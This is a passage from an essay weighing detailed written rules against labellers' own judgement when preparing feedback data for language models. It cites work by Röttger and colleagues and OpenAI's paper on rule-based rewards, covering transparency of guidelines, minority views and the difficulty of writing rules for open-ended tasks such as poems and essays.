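Detailed rules replace the labeller's judgement with the rule writer's. If a policy writer at OpenAI had wrongly thought that every answer about self-harm should include the American hotline, a rule would have spread the mistake to every label, while labellers using their own judgement might have disagreed. Röttger and colleagues warn that a single prescribed view can disregard minority beliefs, especially if the people affected have no part in writing it. OpenAI's paper on rule-based rewards adds that having an AI model apply the rules reduces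 human supervision and may amplify the model's biases.

When instructions are vague, labels follow whichever reading is most common among the hired labellers, and nobody outside the project can inspect that reading. As Röttger and colleagues point out, people can challenge written guidelines, provided the developer publishes them.

The objection is more convincing for qualities that nobody can define well. Points for structure and vocabulary would not identify the better of two poems, and OpenAI acknowledges that its rules are hard to apply to tasks such as writing a good essay. It suggests combining rules with human comparisons, for instance by using a rule to discourage slang and human comparisons to judge overall coherence. Someone still has to decide which rules to write. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already agreed on a policy, and their paper does not address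 how to reach that agreement.
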